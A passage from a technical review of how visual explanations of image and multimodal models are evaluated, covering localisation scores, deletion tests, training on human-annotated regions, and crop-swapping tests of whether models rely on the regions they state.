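
Graded masks fix one fault of object outlines, which give a dog's tail the same weight as its face. But Mohseni and colleagues cut away everything outside the object to remove the effects of unsteady drawing, so their masks can't show grass as evidence for a cow. They also state that their benchmark doesn't measure how faithful an explanation is to the model.

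In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) had workers mark the evidence for an answer, which could lie anywhere in the picture. The workers saw a blurred photograph, a question and the correct answer, and used the mouse to sharpen only as much of the photograph as someone else would need to answer the question. For "What type is the surface?" they sharpened the floor, and for "Which game is being played?" the player and racket. Other people then answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened photographs, compared with 80.0% from the originals, so the sharpened areas usually contained enough information for a person to answer.

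The dataset covers about 60,000 pairs of photographs and questions. Das and colleagues compared the human maps with the attention weights of two question-answering models on a 14 × 14 grid:

| Map | Rank correlation with human maps | After removing human maps that favour the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, four versions | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| General prediction of where people look, without the question | 0.50 | −0.06 |
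| Another person's map | 0.62 | not given |

A map that ignored both the model and the question matched human maps better than the models' attention did. Most of this advantage came from favouring the centre of the image, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the human maps that favour the centre. Blind baselines are evidently as necessary for evidence masks as for object boxes.

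Das and colleagues conclude that the models did not seem to look at the same regions as people. This conclusion assumes that attention weights show what a model used. The low correlation could also mean that the models used much the same evidence as people and that the weights do not show this reliably.

Unlike object masks, evidence maps can include context and change with the question. They still record what is enough for a person to answer it. As Das and colleagues point out, any larger area that contains the marked one is also enough, so the maps don't define a smallest necessary region. Workers also started from a blurred image and had no reason to sharpen things they could already recognise, such as a green field. A faithful map from a model that relied on the field would therefore get a low score.

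### How often the tests rank methods alike

The choice between localisation scores and deletion tests would hardly matter if they nearly always ranked explanation methods in the same order. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues reported results from both for the same ten kinds of map, using PASCAL VOC photographs and brain scans. All ten are related to Grad-CAM, and two are versions of the paper's own method, SVD-Fusion CAM.

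SVD-Fusion CAM uses the strongest spatial patterns in the gradients to vary the weights within each of a layer's grids by location, whereas Grad-CAM gives each grid a single weight. Its "fused" version also combines the last layer's coarse map with a finer one from an earlier layer.

The published scores give the following rank correlations. Relative mass is mass in region divided by the target's share of the image.

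| | Brain scans, deletion | Brain scans, insertion | Photographs, deletion | Photographs, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Relative mass | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

On the photographs, the pointing game and the deletion test almost agree. Two methods that were easy to rule out came last or second to last in every test. Without them, the correlation between the pointing game and deletion is still 0.90 on photographs but −0.10 on brain scans, and the correlation between IoU and deletion on photographs is −0.52. The tests therefore agree about which methods are bad, but not always about which of the others is best. These figures are rough because they come from only eight related methods, and the deletion and insertion scores come from 180 images per dataset.

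The fused version of SVD-Fusion CAM shows how such a disagreement can arise. On brain scans, fusing the two layers raised the pointing-game score from 25.8% to 43.3%, the best of any method. Fusion barely changed the insertion score (from 0.845 to 0.847) but worsened the deletion score from 0.453 to 0.510. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain that, with a finely structured map, the deletion test removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one solid area. They therefore trust deletion less for scans. Their explanation is plausible and fits the known bias of insertion toward some kinds of map, but it also favours their own method, and they did not test it separately.

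LayerCAM, another method related to Grad-CAM, came second in the pointing game on brain scans with 30.7%. When the researchers scrambled only the final classification layer, LayerCAM's maps still had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals. Its good localisation therefore depends little on what the classifier had learned about telling tumours apart.

The paper also helps to separate the reasons for a low localisation score. With the fused method, the map's highest point was inside the tumour for 75.1% of meningiomas, 27.7% of pituitary tumours and 23.6% of gliomas. The average pituitary tumour covers less than one cell of the last layer's grid, so it is hard to hit even for a faithful map. Gliomas are nearly as large as meningiomas, so size can't explain their low score.

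Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect that their classifier recognises gliomas partly by swelling outside the mask, but they did not test this. Work on a different brain-tumour dataset gives the idea some support. Akter and colleagues report that earlier researchers had predicted the type of tumour in that dataset from information outside the tumour.

Localisation and faithfulness tests also ranked methods differently in the CLIP experiments of Moeller and colleagues and in Qiu's work on chest X-rays.

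Faithfulness tests also give conflicting results. *DocXEval* (2026) compared the rankings that such tests give for models that read documents. Five measures agreed strongly and a sixth moderately, but two had no correlation with any of the others. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, finds that deletion, insertion and Remove and Retrain usually rank methods differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a 2020 study in which one measure's highest-ranked method was often another's lowest, and recommends reporting several measures along with their disagreements.

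Fresz and colleagues suggest a check that does not require knowing the right answer. Each image produces its own ranking of the explanation methods, and a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha measures how well these rankings agree. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. A value near 0 means that the average ranking poorly predicts which method will do best on the next image. A high value is necessary but not sufficient, because a test can consistently favor the wrong method, as in the earlier example of 100 cow photographs, where the object finder never scored lower than the faithful method on any image.

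## What happens when models are trained to match the annotations

Most of the work described so far compares a finished model's heat maps with annotated boxes. Researchers can also use the boxes in training, by adding a penalty to the training objective when the model's heat map or attention falls outside the annotated region. This usually raises localisation scores. The model may have started to rely on the annotated objects, or the training may have changed little except its maps.

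### Adding the boxes to the training objective

Liu and colleagues tried this with the captioning model of Xu and colleagues. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts each next word of the human captions. They added a second loss for the attention. If $\alpha_{ti}$ is the weight that the model gives to grid cell $i$ before word $t$, and $\beta_{ti}$ is the target weight, then

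$$L_{\text{attn},t} = -\sum_i \beta_{ti}\log\alpha_{ti}, \qquad L = \sum_t L_{\text{cap},t} + \lambda\sum_t L_{\text{attn},t}$$

Here $L_{\text{cap},t}$ is the ordinary loss for word $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attention loss. The target weights are spread evenly over the word's box and are zero elsewhere. Words with no box, such as "is", add nothing to the attention loss.

This loss, called cross-entropy, depends on how evenly the heat is spread within the box as well as on the mass in region. In the earlier 16-patch map for "hat", the two hat patches hold 0.30 and 0.10 of the heat, which gives a loss of −½(ln 0.30 + ln 0.10) = 1.75. With 0.20 on each patch, the mass in the hat's box is still 0.40, but the loss falls to 1.61. Training therefore treats every part of a box as equally important, including corners that show only background. For "a bride", it pushes attention towards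 the floor beside the dress as much as towards the dress.

These are the average values of mass in region on the Flickr30k test photographs:

| | Uniform map | Trained on captions | Trained on captions and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 0.321 | 0.384 | 0.433 |
| Model's own captions | 0.40 | 0.520 | 0.579 |
| Own captions, small boxes | 0.120 | 0.248 | 0.368 |
| Own captions, medium boxes | 0.373 | 0.537 | 0.612 |
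| Own captions, large boxes | 0.736 | 0.812 | 0.826 |

The training helped most with small boxes, where the size of the region raises a map's score the least. With human captions, more than half of the attention still fell outside the box. One reason is probably that the model sets its attention before it chooses a word. When researchers make it reproduce a human caption, the attention may correspond to a different word that it was about to write.

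The captions also improved slightly. BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of up to four words a caption shares with human captions, rose from 20.1 to 21.0 on Flickr30k. On COCO, where Liu and colleagues had to match nouns to object classes, it rose from 26.9 to 27.6. METEOR, another measure of caption quality, rose from 19.10 to 19.21 on Flickr30k and from 24.46 to 24.78 on COCO.

These gains are no larger than the effect of ordinary differences in implementation. Liu and colleagues' reimplementation of the original model, trained without boxes, scored higher than the published BLEU-4 results by 1.0 points on Flickr30k and 2.6 on COCO. They give only one figure per model, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

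### Do better maps make better captions?

Liu and colleagues also looked for a link between attention and caption quality in the model trained without boxes. They divided the test photographs into three equal groups by mass in region and scored the captions in each. BLEU-4 was 28.1 in the group with the highest mass, 26.1 in the middle group and 25.4 in the lowest. They concluded that more correct attention means better captions.

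The figures show only that the two are correlated across photographs. A picture of one large dog on a lawn is easy to describe, and the dog's large box contains a lot of the model's attention wherever the model puts it. Large boxes could therefore explain much of the correlation, and Liu and colleagues did not control for box size in this comparison.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *More Grounded Image Captioning by Distilling Image-Text Matching Model*, provide a better test because they changed the training and watched both scores. Their captioning model spreads its attention over 36 regions from an object detector. When they trained it with boxes from Flickr30k Entities, the region with the most attention matched the human box for 37.2% of object words, up from 19.8%. They then trained the models further to maximise CIDEr, another measure of shared wording with human captions. The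 localisation score in this table covers objects that the model's own captions named correctly:

| Training | CIDEr | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Without boxes | 57.1 | 14.7 |
| With boxes | 58.9 | 23.1 |
| Without boxes, then for CIDEr | 67.1 | 10.7 |
| With boxes, then for CIDEr | 67.5 | 18.4 |

Training with the boxes improved localisation a lot and the captions a little. Training for CIDEr improved the captions much more but made localisation worse. It also left the two models with almost equally good captions, although one still located objects far better, so correct attention is evidently not needed for a high caption score. Zhou and colleagues explain that CIDEr favours familiar word sequences and does not measure whether the words fit the image.

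### Training gradient maps on boxes

*Improving Visual Grounding by Encouraging Consistent Gradient-based Explanations* (2022) applies the idea to Grad-CAM maps from a model that matches images with text. Its margin-based loss penalises the model unless the heat inside a human-drawn box exceeds the heat outside it by a set amount. The boxes came from Visual Genome and not from Flickr30k Entities. Pointing-game accuracy, in per cent, rose on every test set:

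| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k Entities | 79.1 | 86.6 |
| RefCOCO+, people | 69.4 | 80.3 |
| RefCOCO+, other objects | 53.8 | 64.6 |

The gains carried over to boxes drawn by other annotators, so the model must have learned something general about where named things are. This is a real improvement in phrase grounding, the aim of the work.

Newer systems output a point or a box instead of a heat map. On the RefCOCOg test set, *GroundAnything* (2026) reports an F1 score of 91.0 for points and *GroundingPI* (2026) reports 90.1. A point must land inside the object's mask, much as in the pointing game, but F1 combines the share of points that are correct with the share of objects found, so these scores are not directly comparable with the figures above. With boxes, *GroundAnything* scores 84.4 on RefCOCO+. The point or box is the system's answer and doesn't explain how the system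 found the object.

### Changing the model or changing the map

Training with a loss on the heat map changes the model's weights, but it may have little effect on what the model relies on. In a captioning model, attention may move to the dog in the picture while later layers still predict each word from the previous words, without using the picture.

Gradient maps can mislead in a different way. Suppose a classifier's score for "cow" depends on how much of the grass and how much of the cow is visible, $g$ and $c$, each between 0 and 1:

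$$s = \min(1,\,2g) + 0.1\,c$$

In a photograph where the cow and the grass are both fully visible, the score is 1.1. Removing a little grass doesn't change the score, so the gradient for grass is 0. The gradient for the cow is 0.1, so a gradient map marks only the cow. Yet hiding all the grass lowers the score by 1.0, while hiding the cow lowers it by only 0.1. Training that penalises gradients outside the cow's box could produce a classifier like this, because the penalty is equally low whether the classifier ignores grass or just doesn't respond to small changes in it.

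To tell the two outcomes apart, researchers can hide the annotated object, then an equally large area outside it, and record how far the model's score falls each time. They need to do this both before and after the training. The heat map plays no part in the test, so a misleading map can't affect the result. For a classifier that began by relying on grass, the results might look like this:

| | Map peaks on | Fall when the cow is hidden | Fall when the grass is hidden |
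|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Grass | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| After, if the model's reliance changed | Cow | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| After, if only the map changed | Cow | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Both trained classifiers score a hit in the pointing game. The hiding test distinguishes them, although its result can depend on what fills the hidden area.

Another option is to test the model where its old shortcut no longer works, for example on photos of cows on a beach. A classifier that has stopped relying on grass should do better there than before. However, accuracy on such tests can also rise for reasons unrelated to the annotated regions, as happened in research on visual question answering.

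### The random-region control

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested both kinds of training on a model that answers questions about photographs. It used the human evidence maps that Das and colleagues had collected, which covered about 6% of the training data. One version of the model learned to match people's ranking of image regions with its attention, and another, called HINT, with its gradients.

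The models were tested on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test. For questions about sports, "tennis" might be the most common answer in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly. The original model was right 39.5% of the time. Training the attention left accuracy almost unchanged at 39.4%, while training the gradients raised it to 46.7%.

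Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the layers after the attention could still ignore the image, whereas gradients depend on the whole network. They also hid regions one at a time and ranked them by how much the answer's score changed. This ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention. Attention training seemed to have changed only the map, while gradient training appeared to have made the model rely on the right regions.

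Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the gradient training with the wrong regions. These are their results on VQA-CP, in per cent:

| Regions used for training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Marked by people | 73.9 | 48.2 |
| The opposite of what people marked | 71.2 | 48.0 |
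| Random | 72.0 | 48.1 |

Random regions worked as well as human ones. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss merely disrupted the model's learned associations between questions and answers. This made it worse on the training questions and better on a test where those associations are misleading. They got the same benefit without any regions by penalising every possible answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the training data, which gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

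Training on human regions had some effect on the maps. Shrestha and colleagues measured the share of correct answers for which the region with the largest gradient was not among the three that people considered most important. Training on human regions gave the lowest share, but it was still 70%. The effect was also small in the original HINT results, where the correlation between the model's gradients and the human maps rose only from 0.007 to 0.06, even though accuracy rose by seven points.

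### When human regions do help

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, set out to find a method that passes this control. They also worked on visual question answering, with models that take in a set of detected objects. Besides the ordinary loss for wrong answers, they used four terms based on the regions people had marked:

- The model should answer correctly when it receives only the marked regions.
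- It should be unsure when it receives only the unmarked ones.
- The gradients for unmarked regions should be small.
- The gradients as a whole should resemble the human importance scores.

The first two terms train the model on altered inputs, and the last two act on its explanation. The table gives accuracy on questions whose usual answers differ from those in training. CLEVR-XAI is the set of rendered scenes from Arras and colleagues, GQA has questions about photographs, and VQA-HAT uses the human evidence maps from Das and colleagues.

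| Dataset | No regions | Human regions | Random regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.8 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| GQA | 31.8 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT | 28.8 | 31.2 | 27.5 |

Human regions helped on all three datasets and random regions hurt, so the gain came from the annotations. Accuracy also rose by one to three points on questions with the usual answers, which Shrestha and colleagues' explanation for HINT would not predict.

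Better-matching explanations did not reliably go with better accuracy, however. Across the models trained on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between the two was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. The separate effects of the training terms show why it is so weak:

| Training on CLEVR-XAI | Accuracy, changed answers | Match with human regions | Accuracy with only marked regions | Confidence with only unmarked regions |
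|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 0.29 | 48.8% | 55.2% |
| Plus matching explanations | 41.6% | 0.37 | 61.2% | 64.2% |
| Plus all four terms | 43.8% | 0.23 | 76.7% | 43.6% |

The most accurate model's explanations matched the human regions less well than those of the model trained on answers alone. A researcher who chose among the three models by plausibility would have picked the second model.

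Training probably changed the second model itself and not only its maps, because the model became much better at answering from the marked regions alone, even though its training never hid anything. But it also became more confident when it received only unmarked regions. If it had learned to rely on the marked regions instead of the others, its confidence should have fallen.

Ying and colleagues then examined about 4 million answers. They grouped them by how faithful the explanation was in tests that removed or kept the highest-ranked regions. In the most faithful group, the model was right about 90% of the time when its explanation matched the human regions as well as possible, and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them as badly as possible. In the least faithful group, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well the explanation matched the human regions.

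This is relevant to the proposal that a plausible map should signal a correct answer. The signal seems to work if the map is faithful, and a user who can't tell whether the map is faithful should not rely on the signal. Ying and colleagues add that these trends are not necessarily causal. For instance, scenes with few objects might be easier both to answer questions about and to explain.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, also separated the two effects, using masks in which experts had marked the relevant part of an image. Training with the masks improved models' performance on test images that differed from the training images. But the improvement did not correspond strongly to how far the heat maps had moved towards the masks. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always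 be found in a particular part of the image.

### Maps that improve without masks

Akter and colleagues did not use tumour masks for training in their brain-scan experiment. Instead, they added a loss that rewarded maps for moving with the scan when it was flipped or cropped. This improved localisation, but the deletion, insertion and removal tests showed no consistent gain. The loss can be low even when a map highlights the same shortcut in both versions of a scan.

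The study used 3,064 scans of 233 patients, with each patient's scans kept together in one of five groups. Results for individual tumour types are even less consistent than the averages. For meningiomas, the deletion score improved from 0.69 to 0.41, but the insertion score worsened from 0.96 to 0.90. For gliomas, the insertion score improved from 0.81 to 0.92, but the deletion score worsened slightly.

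On average, the insertion and deletion areas both rose by 0.05, which is better for insertion but worse for deletion. Both would rise if the retrained classifier gave higher probabilities to partly hidden scans, regardless of the order in which pixels were hidden or revealed, so the maps may not explain the change. Comparing each classifier with its own results for a random pixel order would test this.

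Akter and colleagues do not claim that the new maps are less faithful. They used one dataset, one network and one random seed. They also note that they showed some examples of the consistency the loss was supposed to improve but never measured it. They conclude that researchers should report the trained property, localisation and faithfulness separately, and the results support that well.

### Why a training target is weak evidence

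A hit in the pointing game is evidence that a model relied on the object only if hits are more common when it did than when it didn't. Suppose that, before any training on boxes, a map hits the box in 80% of images where the model relied on the object and in 40% where it relied on something else. If the two cases are equally common, the chance that the model relied on the object, given a hit, is

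$$\frac{0.80}{0.80+0.40} = 67\%$$

Training on boxes might raise the two hit rates to 95% and 90%. The pointing-game score would be much higher, but the same calculation would give 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 51%. A hit would then be almost no evidence that the model relies on the object, because the training produces hits whether or not it does.

Testing on new photographs doesn't solve this problem. It rules out that the model memorised the training boxes, but a model can learn to produce heat maps that fall on named objects in any photograph. The improvement from 79.1% to 86.6% on Flickr30k Entities therefore supports the claim that the model locates phrases better, but we would need separate evidence that its heat maps are better explanations.

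Maps from a method that the training did not target are somewhat better evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues used a loss that targeted only the gradients, but the IoU between the region with the most attention and human maps also rose, from 0.57 to 0.63, so the effect had at least spread beyond the gradients.

Tasks with known evidence avoid the problem more directly. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) trains the attention of multimodal language models on several tasks, one of which asks for the position of a single red cell in a 24 × 24 grid. The paper's examples show cleaner attention maps along with correct answers. Regularly correct answers on this task are good evidence that the model used the red cell, whatever its attention map looks like.

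Models can also be trained to do well on hiding tests. Ying and colleagues tested models with only the marked regions visible. Training on images with random regions hidden raised accuracy on this test from 48.8% to 73.6%. Hiding the regions that people considered unimportant instead raised it to 76.9%, so most of the improvement came from getting the model used to missing regions. A fairer test for such models alters images in a way the training did not, for example by moving the object to a new background.

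## Using the annotations to check multimodal language models

A multimodal language model may write a whole paragraph about a photograph, and each word is an output that can have its own heat map. While working towards an answer, some newer models also give the corners of a box in the photograph, receive an enlarged crop of that region, and continue. The box is also a visual explanation, since readers will take it as the part of the photograph the answer came from.

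Researchers have used the Flickr30k and COCO annotations to check both heat maps and stated regions. The advantage of a stated region is that the model receives a crop of that region as a new input, so a researcher can swap in another crop and see whether the answer changes.

### One heat map for every word

Li and colleagues call their method Token Activation Map. At its last step, a language model has a learned list of numbers $v_w$ for every word $w$ it could write, and it chooses the next word by comparing these lists with its current state. The method compares $v_w$ with the model's list $f_j$ for each image patch $j$ instead, and keeps the positive results:

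$$M_w(j) = \max(0,\ f_j \cdot v_w)$$

It then averages the maps of all earlier words, including those in the prompt, giving more weight to words closely related to $w$. It scales this average to fit $M_w$ as well as possible and subtracts it. Finally, it smooths the result with a 3 × 3 filter that favours values near the median.

There are two reasons to doubt that the map is faithful. In models of this design, the patch lists at the last layer do not affect the choice of word, because the model has already taken the information it uses from the patches in earlier layers. The map therefore shows what the model has encoded at each patch, which may differ from what it used. The subtraction can also remove real evidence. If a model wrote "frisbee" partly because the image shows a leaping dog, and "dog" came earlier in the sentence, the method may erase the dog from the map for "frisbee", which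 would raise the localisation score but make the map less faithful.

To score the maps, Li and colleagues had Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, write one-sentence captions for 5,000 COCO photographs. For object words, they used an automatic threshold to turn the map into a region and calculated its IoU with the object's mask. For function words such as "the" and "and", they assumed the correct map is blank, so the score is the share of the image below the threshold. They combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

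| Method | Object words | Function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| With the subtraction only | 22.4 | 69.0 | 33.8 |
| With the filter only | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| Token Activation Map (both) | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| Attention rollout | 5.7 | 96.5 | 10.8 |

Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, scores 96.5 on function words because its maps are nearly empty for every word. The combined score is a sensible guard against rewarding such maps.

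The gain on object words comes more from smoothing than from the subtraction. Adding the subtraction to Grad-CAM raised the object score by about one point, and then applying an ordinary Gaussian blur raised it by another four, to 26.6, nearly as high as with the paper's own filter. A blur makes a speckled map fit an object's outline better regardless of what the model relied on.

The function-word score also depends on a doubtful assumption, because Li and colleagues count pronouns as function words. A model that generates "her" has probably used the part of the image that shows a woman, so a faithful map for "her" would highlight the woman and lose points for it.

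The maps depend on the word. When Li and colleagues replaced each map with the map of a random earlier word, the object score fell to 6.2. This is a fairly easy control, since the earlier words include those of the prompt. Using the map for another object in the same caption would be a harder control.

### Do removal tests fail on generated text?

Li and colleagues measure plausibility instead of running removal tests, because hiding part of a photograph can make the word under study disappear from the text. They add that removal tests require too much computation, with one run for every combination of word and region.

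Both objections apply to tests that let the model write a new caption. A researcher can instead feed the original caption back to the model along with the altered photograph, and read off how probable each word is after the same preceding words. If $I_{\setminus R}$ is the photograph without region $R$, the effect of the region on word $w_i$ is

$$d_i(R) = \log p(w_i \mid I, w_{<i}) - \log p(w_i \mid I_{\setminus R}, w_{<i})$$

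The text is fixed, so no word can disappear from it. One run gives the probabilities of all the words in the caption, so the compute needed depends only on the number of regions.

*Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) describes a test of this kind on InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. A detector finds the object the question is about, and a second program traces its outline. The researchers fill the outline with the image's average colour and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. As a separate measurement, they have the model answer the question again using the altered image.

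Fixing the text narrows the question. After "a knife and", the word "fork" is likely even without a picture, so hiding the fork may change little. This shows that the photograph added little at that point, but not what led the model to begin a sentence about cutlery. The model also has to continue a sentence that it might never have started for the altered photograph, and there is still the usual problem of what to put in place of the hidden region. These are reasons to interpret the results carefully, but not to give up on faithfulness and measure plausibility alone.

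### Boxes for the evidence behind a judgement

Atomic Visual Entailment, a system by Vethiappan and colleagues, judges whether a photograph supports or contradicts a sentence. Two multimodal models make 12 judgements of the sentence, each with a written justification, and a small classifier predicts the final label from the pattern of judgements. The system then takes the justification from a judgement that agrees with the label, and a language model shortens it to a phrase of at most six words. A separate detector, Grounding DINO, finds the phrase in the photograph to produce the stated region.

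For evidence phrases that match an annotation in Flickr30k Entities, Vethiappan and colleagues counted the detector's top region as right if its IoU with a human box was above 0.5. The last row of the table multiplies the first two:

| | Photograph supports the sentence | Photograph contradicts it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matches an annotation | 86.9% | 77.3% | 82.1% |
| Top region right, among matched phrases | 82.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
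| Top region right, among all cases | 71.5% | 65.9% | 68.7% |

Contradictions look slightly easier than supporting cases if only matched phrases count, but harder if all phrases do. The 83.7% is therefore best read together with the 82.1%. Some unmatched regions may be valid evidence left out of the captions, so 68.7% is a lower limit on the true success rate.

The matching is also loose, because the system sends the full phrase to the detector but uses only the main entity to look up the annotation. For the false sentence about a skater, the phrase is "person on bicycle", and its main entity is probably "person". A box around the person would then count as right, even though the bicycle makes the sentence false.

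These scores are weak evidence of how the system reached its label. The classifier receives only the labels, scores and text lengths, not the image or the justifications. The system picks the justification after the label is settled, and the box comes from Grounding DINO, a detector that plays no part in choosing the label. A correct box shows that the phrase names something visible and that Grounding DINO can find it. This helps a person check the label, but it doesn't show which parts of the image the two multimodal models used.

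### Evidence from absence

Vethiappan and colleagues say coverage is lower for contradictions because the evidence often concerns an absent object or a mismatched attribute. Some of this evidence can still be located in the image. If the sentence is "the man is wearing a hat" and his head is bare, a box around his head is a reasonable answer. But for "there is a dog in the park", the evidence is that no part of the photograph contains a dog, so a box around any one part would show only some of the evidence.

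The annotations can't supply a box for something absent either, because workers drew boxes around things that the captions mention and the photograph shows. The phrase-extraction instructions therefore require the answer "NONE" when the only evidence is that something is missing. This is sensible, but it means that nobody scores how the system handles these cases.

Heat maps have the same difficulty. A faithful map for "no dog" might be faintly bright everywhere a dog could stand, and it would look much like a uniform map produced without using the model. Removal tests don't help much, because covering a patch of lawn doesn't remove the evidence, which is the absence of a dog. It can only lower the model's confidence, since a dog might be behind the cover. A better test is to paste a dog into different parts of the photograph and record where it changes the model's answer, which shows which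 parts the original answer depended on.

Researchers can test absence more easily with a crop, because they can choose one that lacks a given object. If a model still reports that object, the report can't have come from the crop.

### Flickr30k boxes as reasoning steps

*Visual CoT* (Shao, Zong and colleagues, 2024) turned existing annotations into training data for models that state a region before they answer. "CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written steps a language model produces before its answer. The dataset has 438,000 question-answer pairs, each with a box around what the paper calls the key region. The largest share, 136,000, comes from Flickr30k.

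For these photographs, GPT-4 wrote questions that require attention to small objects, and the researchers reused the Flickr30k boxes for those objects. So a box that a worker drew to show what "a red cap" refers to became the region "essential for answering" a question about the cap. This is reasonable if the question is about the cap's colour. It is less certain if a model could guess the answer from the rest of the scene, and the annotations don't show whether it could.

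Their model, VisCoT, learned to produce the box first. The system then crops the photograph around the box, and the model answers with both the whole photograph and the crop in view. To find out how much the box matters, Shao and colleagues replaced the model's own box with others. ChatGPT graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for Flickr30k and for DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents:

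| Box | Flickr30k | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|
| None, whole image only | 0.610 | 0.170 |
| Random | 0.627 | 0.208 |
| Centre of the image | 0.653 | 0.220 |
| Chosen by the model | 0.671 | 0.355 |
| Annotated | 0.692 | 0.774 |

On documents, the correct box more than doubled the score. On Flickr30k, a box in the centre of the photograph gave about 70% of the improvement that the model's own boxes did. The model's boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 with the annotated boxes 49.6% of the time, but replacing them all with the annotated boxes raised the score by only 0.021.

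Part of the reason is that the crops are large. The system enlarges every small box to at least 224 × 224 pixels, about a quarter of a typical Flickr30k photograph, so a misplaced crop often still contains the object. The model can also answer many questions from the whole photograph. Shao and colleagues conclude that precise boxes greatly affect performance. Their results support this for documents but hardly for Flickr30k, where a correct box is weak evidence that the model needed it.

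Newer datasets depend less on human annotation. *VG-CoT* (2026) takes its boxes from automatic detectors, as COCO Entities did. *VisReason* (2025) starts with a known box and answer. A generator that already has the answer writes up to three rounds of reasoning, which read like a search narrowing in on the box. If a proposed region doesn't contain the known box, a program enlarges it until it does.

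### Whether a stated step is true

Researchers also check whether the reasoning steps a model writes are true of the photograph. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses other multimodal models as judges. Each judge separates steps that describe the image from steps of pure reasoning, then marks each descriptive step as right or wrong. The best judge's marks correlated at 0.69 with those of two human annotators.

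Uppaal and colleagues call this property "visual faithfulness", but it differs from faithfulness in the sense used for heat maps, since a step can be true of the photograph without influencing the answer. They acknowledge that a model may go straight to the answer and produce the steps afterwards as a justification.

A score for true steps can also mislead when researchers alter the images. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used object detectors to check the steps that models wrote about videos and navigation tasks. The share of confirmed claims fell by 18.2% when they altered the visuals, compared with 3.1% when they reworded the question. They interpret the larger fall as a sign that the models rely on what they see. But a model that ignored the video would write the same steps as before, which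 the detectors would reject, while a model that relied on the video would update its steps and keep its score.

### Swapping the crop

A more direct test changes the region and keeps the rest of the model's reasoning the same. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, ran this test on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that learned by trial and error to zoom in, with rewards for correct answers. They replaced each crop with one from another part of the photograph that barely overlapped the original. In a separate test, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the written reasoning.

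They also asked GPT-4o to answer each question from the crops alone, which measures whether the crops contain enough evidence. The table gives results on the $V^*$ benchmark, which has questions about small objects in large photographs. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | GPT-4o right from the crops alone | Mistake in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
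| DeepEyes | 59.4% | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 41.0% | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| The paper's own model | 75.9% | −17.80 | −3.66 |

For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, mistakes in the text had a clear effect, but the effect of wrong crops was too small to distinguish from chance. On a second benchmark with larger images, wrong crops lowered both models' accuracy by less than one point.

The comparison between text and crops is not quite fair, because a mistake in the text can lead directly to a wrong answer, whereas a wrong crop only removes a close-up and leaves the whole photograph available. The test also keeps the written reasoning fixed. If a model has already written "the crop shows a green flag", it can still answer from that sentence after the crop is swapped, so the test would miss that the crop had mattered. This problem should affect DeepEyes little, because it nearly always zooms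 in only once.

The paper's own model is the most informative case. Liu and colleagues built it on Pixel-Reasoner, adding a reward for small crops that contain enough evidence for another model to answer from. GPT-4o could answer from the new model's crops 75.9% of the time, up from 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner's. Yet wrong crops lowered the new model's score by only 3.66 points. This drop was statistically reliable, but the crops had improved much more than the model's reliance on them had increased.

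#### Swapping crops while the model is still reasoning

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, let the model respond to the wrong crops. Every time it asked for a region, it received a crop of the same shape from somewhere else in the photograph, and it could then write whatever it liked. They tested six open models on five benchmarks. These are the accuracies on $V^*$, in per cent:

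| Model | No cropping | Real crops | Wrong crops | Runs that used up all their crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

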